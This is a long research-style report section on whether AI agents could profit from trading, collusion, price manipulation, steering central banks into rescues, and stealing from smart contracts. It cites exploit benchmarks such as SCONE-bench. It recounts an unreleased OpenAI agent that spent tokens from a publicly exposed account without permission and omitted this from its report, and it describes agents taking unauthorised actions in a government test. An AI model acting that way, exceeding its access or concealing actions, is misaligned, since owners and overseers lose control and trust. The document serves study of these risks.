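| DXAP | 10 weeks, Jun–Aug 2026 | Cryptocurrency futures, mostly simulated money | Small traders on the same exchange | Won 41% of recent trades, against 50% |
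| Wang | 2020, 2022 and Jan–Nov 2026 | 56 large US shares, simulated, 0.05% fee plus price impact | An index fund | No clear excess return in 91 runs |

The losses were often large. In the first Alpha Arena contest, Qwen gained 22 per cent and DeepSeek 5 per cent, but the other four models lost between 31 and 63 per cent. The 32 accounts in the second contest lost about a third of their combined money. The median DX Terminal Pro account lost half its money.

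Fees explain part of this. On DX Terminal Pro, buying a coin and selling it again cost about 4.5 per cent, so an account that did this 15 times with all its money would lose half of it even if prices never moved. The average account made about 86 transactions in three weeks. Barton and colleagues calculate that the DXAP agents lost $217,000 over seven weeks, and would still have lost $148,000 without fees. The agents typically borrowed to hold positions five times as large as the money behind them, even in very volatile coins. More than two fifths of their positions were up by at least 3 per cent at some point in the first day, but about half of those closed at a loss.

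The models were also inconsistent. Qwen won the first Alpha Arena contest with 43 trades. In one part of the second contest, it made 1,418, while the winner, Grok, made 158. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that language models are good at research but bad at weighing the many things that move a share price. He said they mistime their trades, choose the wrong amounts and trade too often.

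Wang tested more closely whether the models can pick shares. In 2026, their average returns ranged from a loss of 0.6 per cent to a gain of 8.1 per cent, while the index fund gained 12.1 per cent and a simple rule that follows rising prices gained 19 per cent. The models beat the index in 2022, but only because they kept much of their money in cash while the market fell. Wang also compared each trade with the same trade in a random share from the same industry. The real trades ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where the 50th means no skill.

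The models preferred companies with good news. By the time they could trade, at the next morning's opening, prices had mostly adjusted to the news. Two of the models earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines or replaced them with another company's.

### Telling skill from luck

Partway through the first Alpha Arena contest, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. The blog post *Zero alpha* argues that a trader who picked at random could easily have done the same. Both models later lost most of their gains. Nof1 itself warned in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that early successes might be luck.

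Even a year is too short to detect a modest advantage. In Wang's test, two runs of the same model on the same market ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. The standard error of one run's yearly excess return, after adjusting for risk, was about 7.2 points. A trader who beat the market by 5 points a year would therefore need about eight years of results to show it by the usual statistical standard. None of the 91 runs had an advantage near Medallion's, which would have shown up within a year.

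Tests on past data can cover longer periods than live tests, but a model may remember how prices moved. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of Wang's six models, could recall how individual shares moved in 2022, and its answers had a correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. Mistakes with dates can be as misleading. A simple rule for trading on company news seemed to earn 32 basis points a trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, because some of the headlines came out after the market had closed. When the rule could use each headline only after publication, it lost 6.7 basis points a trade. Live tests such as the 50-day LiveTradeBench avoid both problems, but nobody can run a new model on the same days.

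All of this evidence is about fairly simple agents. Wang tested small and mid-size models that made one decision a week from public information, without tools. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that the agents in these contests should do better inside a top hedge fund, with its private research and cheaper trading. Moran has tracked 11 such contests, and the median model made money in only two. Stronger models alone may not be enough. Barton and colleagues gave several leading models 416 real situations from their records and found no measurable difference in the quality of the models' decisions.

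The public results may also leave out the best systems. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, points out that anyone whose AI agent starts making money has good reason to keep quiet about it.

### Where the money is going

Some people have already made a lot of money from AI traders that trade badly or not at all. Yu and colleagues studied cryptocurrency projects that sold tokens linked to an AI investment agent. Only three of ten prominent projects actively traded pooled money, and the researchers couldn't confirm that software made the decisions in those three. Across 11 agents with public accounts, the agents' own funds held more than $30 million in paper gains, while people who had bought the tokens lost a total of $192 million. The top 1 per cent of wallets made $1.81 billion. Their owners profited from other people's hopes for AI trading by selling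 tokens before the price fell. Yu and colleagues work for investment and cryptocurrency companies, which makes their unflattering results more credible.

Established firms are using AI while keeping people in charge. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of the firms in a survey regularly use generative AI. Traders told Risk.net in November 2026 that AI agents were a long way from replacing them, citing the risk of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Traders have an obvious interest in giving that answer. In another Risk.net article, *AI could shrink trader roles*, one senior manager wonders whether to replace ten traders with eight AI agents, an engineer and a risk manager.

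Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, also expects supervised agents with limited freedom in the near term. An AI agent at a trading firm would have the private data, low trading costs and capital that the contestants lacked, but the firm would own the profits and someone would check its trades. An agent trading on its own would avoid those checks, but it would start with little money and only public information.

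## Collusion, manipulation and the gaming of public support

In the previous section's example, ten AI systems with the same correct forecast each lost $1.2 million because together they bought too much. If they had shared a single $111 million order, each would have made $37,000. Economists call it **tacit collusion** when rivals hold back like this without agreeing to. Traders can also profit from **price manipulation**, or from a rescue after building up risks that a central bank can't allow to go wrong. These gains come from changing the market instead of predicting it, so some of the limits on a trader who only forecasts well may not apply.

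### Rivals that learn to hold back

Research on collusion between learning programs grew quickly after *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which simulated two firms that sold similar products. Each firm used a simple program to set its price. The program was given both firms' prices from the previous round and learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate, but they still settled on high prices and typically captured 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made.

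When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both returned to high prices some rounds later. This retaliation made undercutting unprofitable. The programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to learn this strategy.

Colluding in a financial market is harder, because a trader sees the market price but not the orders that rivals sent. The incentives are similar, though. Take the share from the previous section that trades at $10 and is worth $12, where every 1,000 shares of buying adds 10 cents to the price. A single AI system that knew the value would buy 10,000 shares and make $10,000. Two such systems could do any of the following:

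| | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 6,667 each | $11.33 | $4,444 each |
| Both hold back | 5,000 each | $11.00 | $5,000 each |
| One cheats | 7,500 and 5,000 | $11.25 | $5,625 and $3,750 |

Cheating earns a system an extra $625 once. If the other system responds by competing, the cheater then loses $556 in every round until both hold back again. Two rounds of punishment are enough to make cheating unprofitable, provided both systems expect to keep meeting.

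With ten systems, competition would cut their combined profit to about $3,300, or $331 each, while holding back would earn them $1,000 each. But one that cheated could make $3,025, and the others would have to punish it for more than three rounds to cancel that gain. So collusion is worth more when there are many rivals, but it is also harder to sustain. Collusion can stop competition from eroding the systems' combined profit, but however many take part, it can't raise that profit above the $10,000 that one system would make alone.

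### A market with learning traders

The fullest study of this in finance is by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. They start from Kyle's model, in which an informed trader hides among uninformed ones, and change it so that several informed traders meet again and again. Each round has a new asset that expires at the end of the round, much like an option on its last day. Four kinds of participant trade it:

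- Informed speculators, at least two of them, know exactly what the asset will be worth.
- Noise traders buy and sell at random.
- Information-insensitive investors ignore the news. They buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above, as some pension funds and chart-watchers do.
- A market maker takes the other side of whatever is left over, and sets the price.

The market maker dislikes holding a large position and also dislikes setting a wrong price. She picks the price p that gives the lowest expected value of

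(y + z)² + θ(p − v)²

Here y is the net buying by speculators and noise traders, z is the net buying by information-insensitive investors, v is the asset's value and θ is a small fixed weight. When information-insensitive investors trade heavily, the first term dominates, and the price mostly balances supply and demand. When there are few of them, the market maker sets the price close to her best guess of v, as in Kyle's original model.

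Dou and colleagues then replace the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face and a column for every order size. A situation consists of the previous round's price and value and the current value. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from placing that order in that situation. After each round, the program updates the one cell it used:

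new estimate = (1 − w) · old estimate + w · (profit just made + ρ · best estimate for the next situation)

The weight w controls how fast old experience loses influence on the program's estimates, and ρ controls how much later profit counts. Most of the time the program places the order with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks an order at random to explore, less often as training goes on. The program has no information about its rivals or about how the market maker sets prices.

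The researchers measure collusion by comparing the programs' average profit, π(C), with the profit from ordinary competition, π(N), and from a perfect cartel, π(M):

Δ = (π(C) − π(N)) / (π(M) − π(N))

This measure is 0 under competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. In the example with two systems, an average profit of $4,900 would give (4,900 − 4,444)/(5,000 − 4,444), or about 0.82. Dou and colleagues also require that a trader could gain in the short run, at the others' expense, by abandoning the collusive strategy. They find collusion in a wide range of simulated markets, and it arises in two ways.

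### Punishment triggered by the price

Early in training, the programs mostly place random orders, and large orders look most profitable. Then they all start placing large orders at once, and their profit estimates for those orders fall. The programs still experiment occasionally, and small orders turn out to earn more when the last price moved only moderately in response to the news. When every program places small orders, the next price move is also moderate, so the pattern sustains itself. After an unusually large price move, the programs return to large orders for a while, because those still earn the most in that situation. This punishes a program that breaks the pattern with a larger order, since its order causes such a move.

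This kind of collusion only works if cheating can be detected from the price. In the two-system example, cheating raises the price from $11 to $11.25. If noise traders usually move the price by 2 or 3 cents, an extra 25 cents is obvious. If they usually move it by a dollar, nobody can tell. The collusion also requires plenty of information-insensitive investors. Without them, the market maker looks for information in every order, the speculators already trade cautiously to hide what they know, and it is again too hard to tell from the price who did what. Dou and colleagues prove that even perfectly rational traders couldn't sustain such collusion in those conditions.

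### A shared learning mistake

The programs often collude in noisy markets anyway, because they overreact to bad luck. Suppose a large order earns $5,000 on average but can turn out $15,000 better or worse depending on what noise traders do, while a small order reliably earns $4,000. A program with a correct estimate of $5,000 places the large order, has bad luck and loses $10,000. If it gives the new result half the weight, and ignoring later rounds, its estimate drops to −$2,500. It switches to small orders and may never try the large one again. With good luck, its estimate would have risen to $12,500, but it would have kept placing large orders until experience corrected the figure. Only the error caused by bad luck lasts, so all the programs become too cautious. Because they do so together, they all make more money.

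Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The two respond differently to the market around them:

| | Punishment by price | Learning mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Appears when | Noise is low and many investors ignore news | Noise is high or few investors ignore news |
| More noise | Weakens collusion | Strengthens it |
| More patient traders | Strengthen it | Have little effect |
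| Fewer informed traders | Strengthen it | Strengthen it |
| Who mainly pays | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |

The last row comes from Dou and colleagues' March 2025 draft. Goldstein (2026) adds in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that when they varied only the noise level, collusion appeared at low and high levels but not in between.

Either way, prices reflect less of what the speculators know. In the two-system example, collusion leaves the $12 share at $11 instead of $11.33. The simulated markets also became less liquid, meaning they were worse at absorbing random orders. Dou and colleagues' 2024 draft describes a paradox in which collusion sustained by price-based punishment needs informative prices but makes them less informative. If managers and lenders learn from prices, as Bond and colleagues argue, less informative prices do harm beyond the money that changes hands.

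Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the researchers say there is no agreement or intent. The distinction matters less here than in competition cases, where courts generally look for evidence of communication, because the profits are the same either way. They go to the firms that run the programs, whose managers might not know that their software is colluding.

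The learning mistake is probably a poor guide to advanced AI, because a better learner would notice that large orders are profitable and place them. The March 2025 draft argues that no trader would want to upgrade to a better learner, because rivals would follow and everyone would end up worse off. But high-frequency traders faced the same choice about speed and upgraded anyway. Punishment by price is more likely to last, because it doesn't depend on a mistake and patient, rational traders would use it too.

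### Language models, petrol stations and dealers

Q-learning is far simpler than the language models behind today's AI agents. *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares the two in a simulated investment fund. Each investor decides whether to withdraw early, and early withdrawals hurt those who stay. Everyone should leave if the fund's investments are bad enough and stay if they are good enough. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do. In that range, the Q-learning investors all switched from staying to leaving at the same point. Some of the language models stayed while others left, because copies with identical instructions made different guesses about one another.

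This suggests that language models coordinate less, but it isn't a test of collusion, because the models faced the decision only once and had no chance to reward or punish anyone. They also coordinated well when each received a slightly different private signal about the quality of the fund's investments instead of seeing it directly. When the investments could default, a few bad experiences led the Q-learning investors to withdraw even from sound funds, much like the traders that gave up on large orders.

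Language models seem to behave differently when they interact repeatedly. Anand and colleagues cite work by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), who had language models set prices for competing firms over many rounds. The models learned to keep prices high within a few hundred rounds, rather than hundreds of thousands. This result weakens an objection to the earlier research, which was that no real market would stay stable long enough for programs to learn to collude.

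The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how often and how fast they changed prices. Stations with no nearby competitor earned no more after adopting the software. In areas with two stations, profit margins didn't change if only one station adopted it but rose if both did (by 28 per cent in a 2020 version of the study). The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which fits the idea that the software gradually learned not to undercut the other station.

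Petrol stations, however, can collude unusually easily. Each faces the same one or two rivals every day and can see their prices within minutes, and nobody can quickly open a new station nearby. A share trader faces many rivals, can't identify most of them, and may meet new ones at any time. The petrol result probably applies best to small markets where a few firms quote prices to one another.

Human dealers provide a precedent. Christie and Schultz (1994) looked at 100 heavily traded shares on Nasdaq, where dealers could quote prices in steps of an eighth of a dollar. For 70 of them, dealers almost never used the odd eighths, which kept the bid-ask spread at 25 cents or more. Soon after newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the largest shares began using odd eighths, and spreads fell sharply. The dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle an investor lawsuit. American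 officials found recordings of dealers pressing one another to stick to the convention, so the dealers did need to talk to maintain it, though software might not.

Nobody has comparable evidence about AI traders because, as Goldstein explains, researchers can't see which firms use which algorithms. He argues that the simulations are still credible because an algorithm can't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. That is true of Q-learning, but the simulated markets differ from real ones, since every speculator in them runs the same program with the same settings and meets the same few rivals throughout. Unlike Q-learning algorithms, language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

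### Moving the price on purpose

Buying a share to push up its price doesn't normally make money, because selling it pushes the price back down, so a manipulator needs other investors to react. Suppose good news raises a share's value from $10 to $11, and each 1,000 shares bought or sold moves the price by 10 cents. Two AI systems together buy 20,000 shares at an average of $11, which takes the price from $10 to $12. Investors who chase rising prices then buy 10,000 shares and push it to $13. The systems sell all their shares at an average of $12, which takes the price down to $11, and make $20,000. If the other investors hadn't bought, the same sales would have taken the price from $12 to $10, and the systems would have made nothing.

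Cooperation is difficult near the bubble's peak because each system wants to sell first. The first to sell makes $15,000 and the other only $5,000. A system that refuses to join in is also hard to punish, because there is little profit to take away if the bubble never gets large.

Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, reports joint work with Goldstein and Ji on whether learning programs can overcome these problems. They gave the programs a planning component to anticipate how current trades would affect later prices. The simulated market also included trend-chasers and arbitrageurs with too little money to correct every mispricing. When trend-chasing was strong, the programs learned to buy together, push a price above what the news justified, and then sell together. They coordinated without communicating, using a more elaborate version of punishment by price.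 Goldstein considers this more worrying than ordinary collusion because it makes prices more volatile as well as less informative.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) adds that coordination would make manipulation harder to detect, because no single trader would be large enough to stand out. Manipulation is cheapest in thinly traded assets, where small orders move the price, but those markets have little money in them. The systems in the example can't take more than the trend-chasers and other traders bring, and trend-chasers who keep losing will eventually stop or run out of money.

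Posting large offers and then cancelling them, the trick described in the first section, is called spoofing. It works on traders who learn from the order book instead of from past prices. Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated an exchange where some traders used the standing offers to predict prices and others ignored them. The traders who used the order book generally helped prices to reflect value, but they also made the market vulnerable, because a simple spoofer could mislead them, distort prices and reduce the total gains from trade. The experiment suggests that AI traders that learn from order books could be among the victims. It doesn't show that an AI system would discover spoofing, because Wang and Wellman wrote the spoofer's rules themselves.

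Price impact can itself make manipulation profitable. If a large order moves the price less than many small orders of the same total size, as the square-root rule might suggest, a trader could buy in small pieces and sell in one block at a profit. The strategy fails if the effect of the small orders fades before the sale. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) examines whether a learning program could find manipulation of this general kind, and notes that errors in estimating price impact can severely undermine it.

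In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026), Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues used two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies to train programs to behave like a careful arbitrageur, a trend-chaser and a manipulator. The manipulator had the fewest spells of heavy losses, but its spells lasted the longest. This is weak evidence about manipulation, because the programs traded at historical prices they couldn't move, and the "manipulator" was a program that earned a bonus for trading a lot. The findings also rest on one training run per set-up, and the researchers judged the length of the spells by eye.

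A manipulator can lose money moving prices in one market and earn much more from the effect in a larger one. India's securities regulator accused the trading firm Jane Street of this in 2025. The regulator said that on one day in January 2024 the firm lost 616 million rupees trading bank shares and futures, but that these trades moved an index of bank shares and helped it make 7.35 billion rupees on options. The regulator temporarily barred the firm and ordered it to give up 48.4 billion rupees (about $570 million) in alleged unlawful gains. Jane Street denied manipulation and described the trades as ordinary arbitrage. The case also shows how visible such profits become, though it involved a firm run by people, not an AI system acting for itself.

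### Steering a central bank into a rescue

A central bank can create money, so it can be a far richer counterparty than any group of trend-chasers. When banks or important markets run short of cash, it often lends to them or buys assets to stop prices collapsing. A fund that makes $300 million in each of four years out of five and loses its whole $1 billion in the fifth averages a gain of $40 million a year. If central bank intervention limits the fifth-year loss to $200 million, the average gain rises to $200 million a year.

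Economists call the resulting temptation to take bigger risks moral hazard, and it is much older than AI. Central banks would like to promise not to rescue the reckless, but few traders believe such promises, because in a crisis officials have little time to work out who has been reckless and who is only short of cash.

Brunnermeier argues that AI could turn this temptation into a strategy. He calls the underlying problem **asymmetric understanding**, in which one side can predict how the other will respond, while the other systematically misreads it. In ordinary markets, one side may know facts that the other doesn't, but both think about the world in similar terms. An AI system can study a central bank's published speeches, minutes and decades of decisions, but the system's own reasoning may be impossible to translate into terms that officials can follow. Brunnermeier thinks traders could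 have this advantage even if the central bank used its own AI tools.

His argument about rescues runs as follows:

1. AI traders learn what makes the central bank intervene, and which risks its tests overlook.
2. They arrange their borrowing and holdings so that, if things go wrong, important markets will be in danger too.
3. Officials see what looks like an ordinary shortage of cash, even if the traders have really made losses they can't cover.
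4. The central bank lends or buys assets, and the traders keep gains that they would otherwise have lost.

Brunnermeier compares the trap to a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators thought the move was a mistake and understood its purpose only later. A similar threat could push a central bank to keep interest rates low, because raising them would break a financial system that traders had made fragile. Predictable policy makes this worse, since traders who feel safe borrow more.

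He presents all this "in a speculative way" and thinks that AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh the dangers. As evidence that agents can exceed their instructions, he cites a British government test in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, but the test did not involve central banks. Anand and colleagues mention the closest simulation, in which two Q-learning traders could set off a currency attack. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, had earlier concluded that AI could either increase the risk of crises or help stabilise the financial system.

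Part of the argument doesn't depend on AI. In September 2022, British government bonds fell so fast that pension funds which had borrowed against them had to sell, and this pushed prices down further. The Bank of England then bought £19.3 billion of bonds in under three weeks. On the day it announced the purchases, the yield on 30-year bonds fell by about a percentage point, which raised their price by well over a tenth. The pension funds hadn't planned the crisis, but anyone who foresaw the rescue could have made a large profit by holding 30-year bonds.

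Planning such a crisis would be much harder than foreseeing a rescue. The programs in the collusion studies learned from hundreds or hundreds of thousands of rounds, whereas large rescues happen a few times a decade, under different officials and rules. An AI system would have to work out its plan by reasoning, with little chance to practise. It would also have to hold assets that the authorities would choose to protect. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the American authorities protected all its depositors, but its shareholders lost their entire investment.

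The trader, or group of colluding traders, would also have to be big enough to endanger a whole market. That would take many billions of dollars in holdings, and lenders willing to supply most of the money. A system that started with $10,000 couldn't get rich this way, though an institution that was already very large could use this strategy to avoid losing what it had.

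## Theft from automated financial software

An AI system with almost no money could still steal, because theft doesn't require a forecast, a lender or anyone willing to trade. The best measurements of what such a system could steal come from **smart contracts**, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move funds by fixed rules without human involvement. A blockchain is a shared public record of who owns what, and cryptocurrencies such as ether run on one. A smart contract might take deposits and lend them out, or let people exchange one cryptocurrency for another.

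A smart contract pays anyone who meets its conditions, even if its programmer wrote them incorrectly, whereas bank staff can hold up a suspicious payment. Anyone can see how much money the contract holds, and its code is often public. Researchers can therefore copy a blockchain as it stood on a given day, let an AI agent attack the copy, and count the money it takes without harming anybody. This shows them how much a thief could gain from a flaw, which they can only guess for most other software.

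### What agents took in simulation

The first large test of this kind was SCONE-bench, which Xiao, Killian and colleagues published in December 2025 through a research programme at MATS and the AI company Anthropic. It contains 405 contracts that real attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025, and excludes thefts that relied on stolen passwords or deceiving people. An agent had an hour to find a contract's flaw and write a program to take the money, and each model got eight tries. Together, ten models succeeded on 207 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

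Many of these thefts could have appeared in the models' training data. A fairer test is the 34 contracts that attackers robbed after that data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of them, for a total of $4.6 million. A year earlier, agents succeeded on only 2 per cent of the cases, worth about $5,000.

Two contracts made up 92 per cent of the $4.6 million. The other 17 came to about $370,000, an average of about $22,000 each. On one of the two large contracts, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because Opus also attacked other pools of money with the same weakness. Xiao and colleagues found that the size of a theft had almost no relation to how complicated the code was and depended mainly on how much money the contract held. A benchmark's total therefore depends heavily on whether it happens to include a few contracts that hold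 a lot of money.

### Searching without knowing where the flaws are

In a later experiment, running an agent once on one contract cost an average of $1.22. One run on each of the 34 contracts would cost about $41 and might bring in millions, but no real thief could expect such a return, because the researchers had already picked contracts with a flaw worth exploiting. Xiao and colleagues say this selection makes it impossible to calculate a profit from the benchmark. On one blockchain alone, people created 9.4 million contracts between April and October 2025, and one run on each would cost about $11.5 million.

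The researchers filtered those 9.4 million contracts down to 2,849 to better match the situation a real thief would face. Each had published code, managed a token that people had traded recently, and had at least $1,000 available on exchanges. None had a known flaw. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218, or $109 per flaw.

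Let p be the chance that a contract has a flaw the agent can exploit, R the average sum a flaw yields, and c the cost of one run. The expected profit per contract is then

pR − c

Here p is 2 in 2,849, R is $1,847 and c is $1.22. That makes pR about $1.30, so the agent earns about 8 cents after costs, on average, for each contract it searches.

This profit could easily have been a loss. If such a search finds two flaws on average, it will find one or none about 41 per cent of the time by chance, and neither flaw was worth enough by itself to cover the $3,476 cost. That figure also leaves out the researchers' time, and a real thief would have to hide the money and risk prison.

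Falling costs would make the search more profitable. Over four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model had to process to produce a successful exploit fell by about 70 per cent. If the cost of every run fell as much, the same search would cost $1,036 and make a profit of $2,658, about twelve times the original. But even a free search of these contracts would yield only $3,694.

Cheaper runs would also make it worth searching contracts that hold less money. The researchers' last filter removed about 20,650 contracts with less than $1,000 available. If an agent found flaws in these at the same rate, it would find 14 or 15, worth at most about $14,500 in total. Searching these contracts would have cost $25,000 at 2025 prices, but would cost about $7,500 if prices fell by 70 per cent. To make much more than this, a thief needs an agent that can find flaws in contracts holding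 a lot of money.

### Stronger agents in 2026

Anthropic's next test included such contracts. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) used 12 thefts reported since the start of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release because of its skill at attacking software, succeeded on all 12 and took about $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million.

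A few cases again accounted for much of the difference. Only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 could steal from a contract of the Truebit project, and only Mythos Preview could steal from one of Makina's. The real attacker took about $26 million from Truebit in January 2026, so that contract alone could account for most of the $35 million.

Cheng and colleagues calculate that the revenue of Claude models since Opus 4.5 has doubled every 0.7 months, compared with every 1.1 months for earlier ones. This trend can't continue for long. At the faster rate, revenue would grow from $35 million to $100 billion, roughly the total held in smart contracts, in about eight months. Mythos Preview has also solved every case in the test, so a better model could score higher only by taking more money from the same 12 contracts.

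OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a similar test, based on 117 serious flaws that human reviewers had found in 40 audits of smart-contract code. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71 per cent at stealing the funds, compared with 33.3 per cent for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Agents were worse at finding and repairing flaws than at stealing funds. Many of the most widely used contracts have had far more scrutiny than those in EVMbench and may be harder to rob.

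In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) reached a much less alarming result. They collected 22 real thefts that happened after all the models they tested had been released. The best agent identified the flaw in 65 per cent of the cases it was graded on. But when five agents each tried to exploit all 22, none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents spent most of their six hours reading code, gave up after repeated failures, or couldn't put all the necessary steps together. Zhou works for BlockSec, a security company with an interest in finding that human experts are still needed.

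Differences in the set-up could explain part of the gap. SCONE-bench agents started with a summary of each contract's balances, eight tries, and a million units of cryptocurrency, worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more at 2025 prices. Peng and colleagues' agents had to look up the balances and arrange their own funds. Peng and colleagues also ran their tests in February and March, before Mythos Preview was available. Its success on all 12 of Anthropic's cases suggests that a rate of zero is out of date, though the two studies used different thefts.

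### Real thefts

Hackers have begun to use these abilities. Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports that two thefts in April 2026 took almost $600 million. The attackers are widely believed to be linked to North Korea, and according to the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, they appear to have used AI to choose their targets and design the attacks.

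Evidence that AI was involved in a theft is rarely conclusive, because the loss looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote the program that took the money. In an article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange LCX, Natalie Newson of the security firm CertiK looks for changes in attackers' behaviour. CertiK counted 73 thefts in the first half of 2026 from code that had been in use for at least a year, compared with 45 in the whole of 2025. An increase would be expected if AI had made it easy to search old code, but it could also be partly because there is more old code every year.

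The largest theft on record relied mainly on getting access through people. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance's early findings suggested that an engineer's laptop gave them a way to approve withdrawals (Matthews, 2026, *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*). TRM Labs attributed the attack to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking unit. Binance later said that fake job interviews and an internal AI tool had played a part (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*). SCONE-bench excludes thefts of this type, so we can learn little from it about how much AI could help with them.

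In all these cases, people used AI to steal for themselves or for a government. The best-documented case of an AI agent taking cryptocurrency on its own initiative involved almost no money. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was updating a trading app in June 2026. The model needed tokens to pay fees on a test network, where tokens have little real value, and failed to get any for free. It then checked 362 accounts whose passwords were public, found one with enough tokens and spent them.

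The model's logs show that it considered whether it had permission and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the password was public and the tokens had no cash value. It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered the spending in an audit three months later. The model used the tokens only to finish its task and had no plan to get rich. This fits Omohundro's argument that a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire resources.

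### When taking money is theft

The first section defined theft as taking assets without the owner's consent. With smart contracts, people disagree about what the owner consented to. Some say anyone who deposits money in a public program accepts whatever its code allows. Others say depositors agree only to what the program is evidently meant to do, just as a bank's customers don't agree to let strangers empty a faulty cash machine.

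American courts have had difficulty with this question. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of a thinly traded token on Mango Markets, a lending and trading platform run by smart contracts. He then borrowed about $110 million of other people's deposits against his paper gains, with no intention of repaying it. He later returned about $67 million and said he had used the platform as its developers designed it. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024.

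In May 2025, the judge overturned all three convictions. He threw out two because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. He acquitted Eisenberg of the third, wire fraud, because prosecutors hadn't proved that Eisenberg told the platform anything false. The platform had no rule against what he did and didn't require him to promise repayment.

The second case concerns Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Prosecutors accused them of taking about $25 million in 12 seconds in April 2023 from automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain. Those traders profited by buying just ahead of other people's orders and reselling at a higher price. Prosecutors said the brothers had tricked the system that puts transactions in order. The defence said they had outcompeted predatory traders. The jury couldn't agree, and the judge declared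 a mistrial in November 2025. Prosecutors then asked for a new trial.

Economically, both cases look like taking, since neither produced anything of value. In the second case, even the victims' income came mostly from other traders. The legal uncertainty matters for AI agents because fraud normally requires an intention to deceive. If an owner tells an agent to earn as much as it can within the rules, and the agent finds a contract that pays out by mistake, the owner may not know how the agent made the money. The agent might also conclude, as OpenAI's model did, that access available to anyone counts as permission.

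### How much a thief could keep

OpenAI puts the assets in smart contracts at more than $100 billion. Stealing all of them would yield only about a tenth of the trillion dollars considered in earlier sections. Selling the stolen tokens would push down their price, and people would lose confidence in them. After the April thefts, investors pulled out of one platform and a second platform failed.

Competition reduces the return further. Four days after Xiao and colleagues' agents found one of their two flaws, a real attacker found it independently and took about $1,000. An anonymous "white-hat", a hacker who breaks in to protect the owners, rescued the money exposed by the other flaw. If five thieves each spent $3,476 on the same search, they would together spend more than $17,000 to compete for $3,694. Krueger described the same problem among people seeking import licences.

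Defenders can use the same agents at much lower cost, because a developer has to search only one contract before releasing it, while GPT-5 had to search about 1,400 to find each flaw. In Glode and Ordoñez's terms, this is the cheap, general kind of protection that makes taking harder for everyone. But the best agent in Peng and colleagues' larger test found only 47.5 per cent of the known flaws, and the score did not account for false alarms. Contracts already in use are also often hard to repair. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developers of one faulty contract and found no way to contact the developer of the other.

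A thief may also lose money after taking it. In 2022, an attacker created about $570 million worth of Binance's own token but got away with only around $115 million after the company intervened. In the 2026 theft, the companies behind two tokens tied to the dollar froze about $1.8 billion within 40 minutes, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that can freeze them, and the thieves still held about $2.4 billion in those two currencies.

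Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of the stolen money, had been frozen by 22 November. Another $2.35 billion was still in accounts linked to the attack, where anyone could watch it move. The thieves had sent $149 million in bitcoin through services that mix many people's payments to hide their origin. SecurityWeek's *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance* (2026) reports a seizure that may overlap with the frozen sum.

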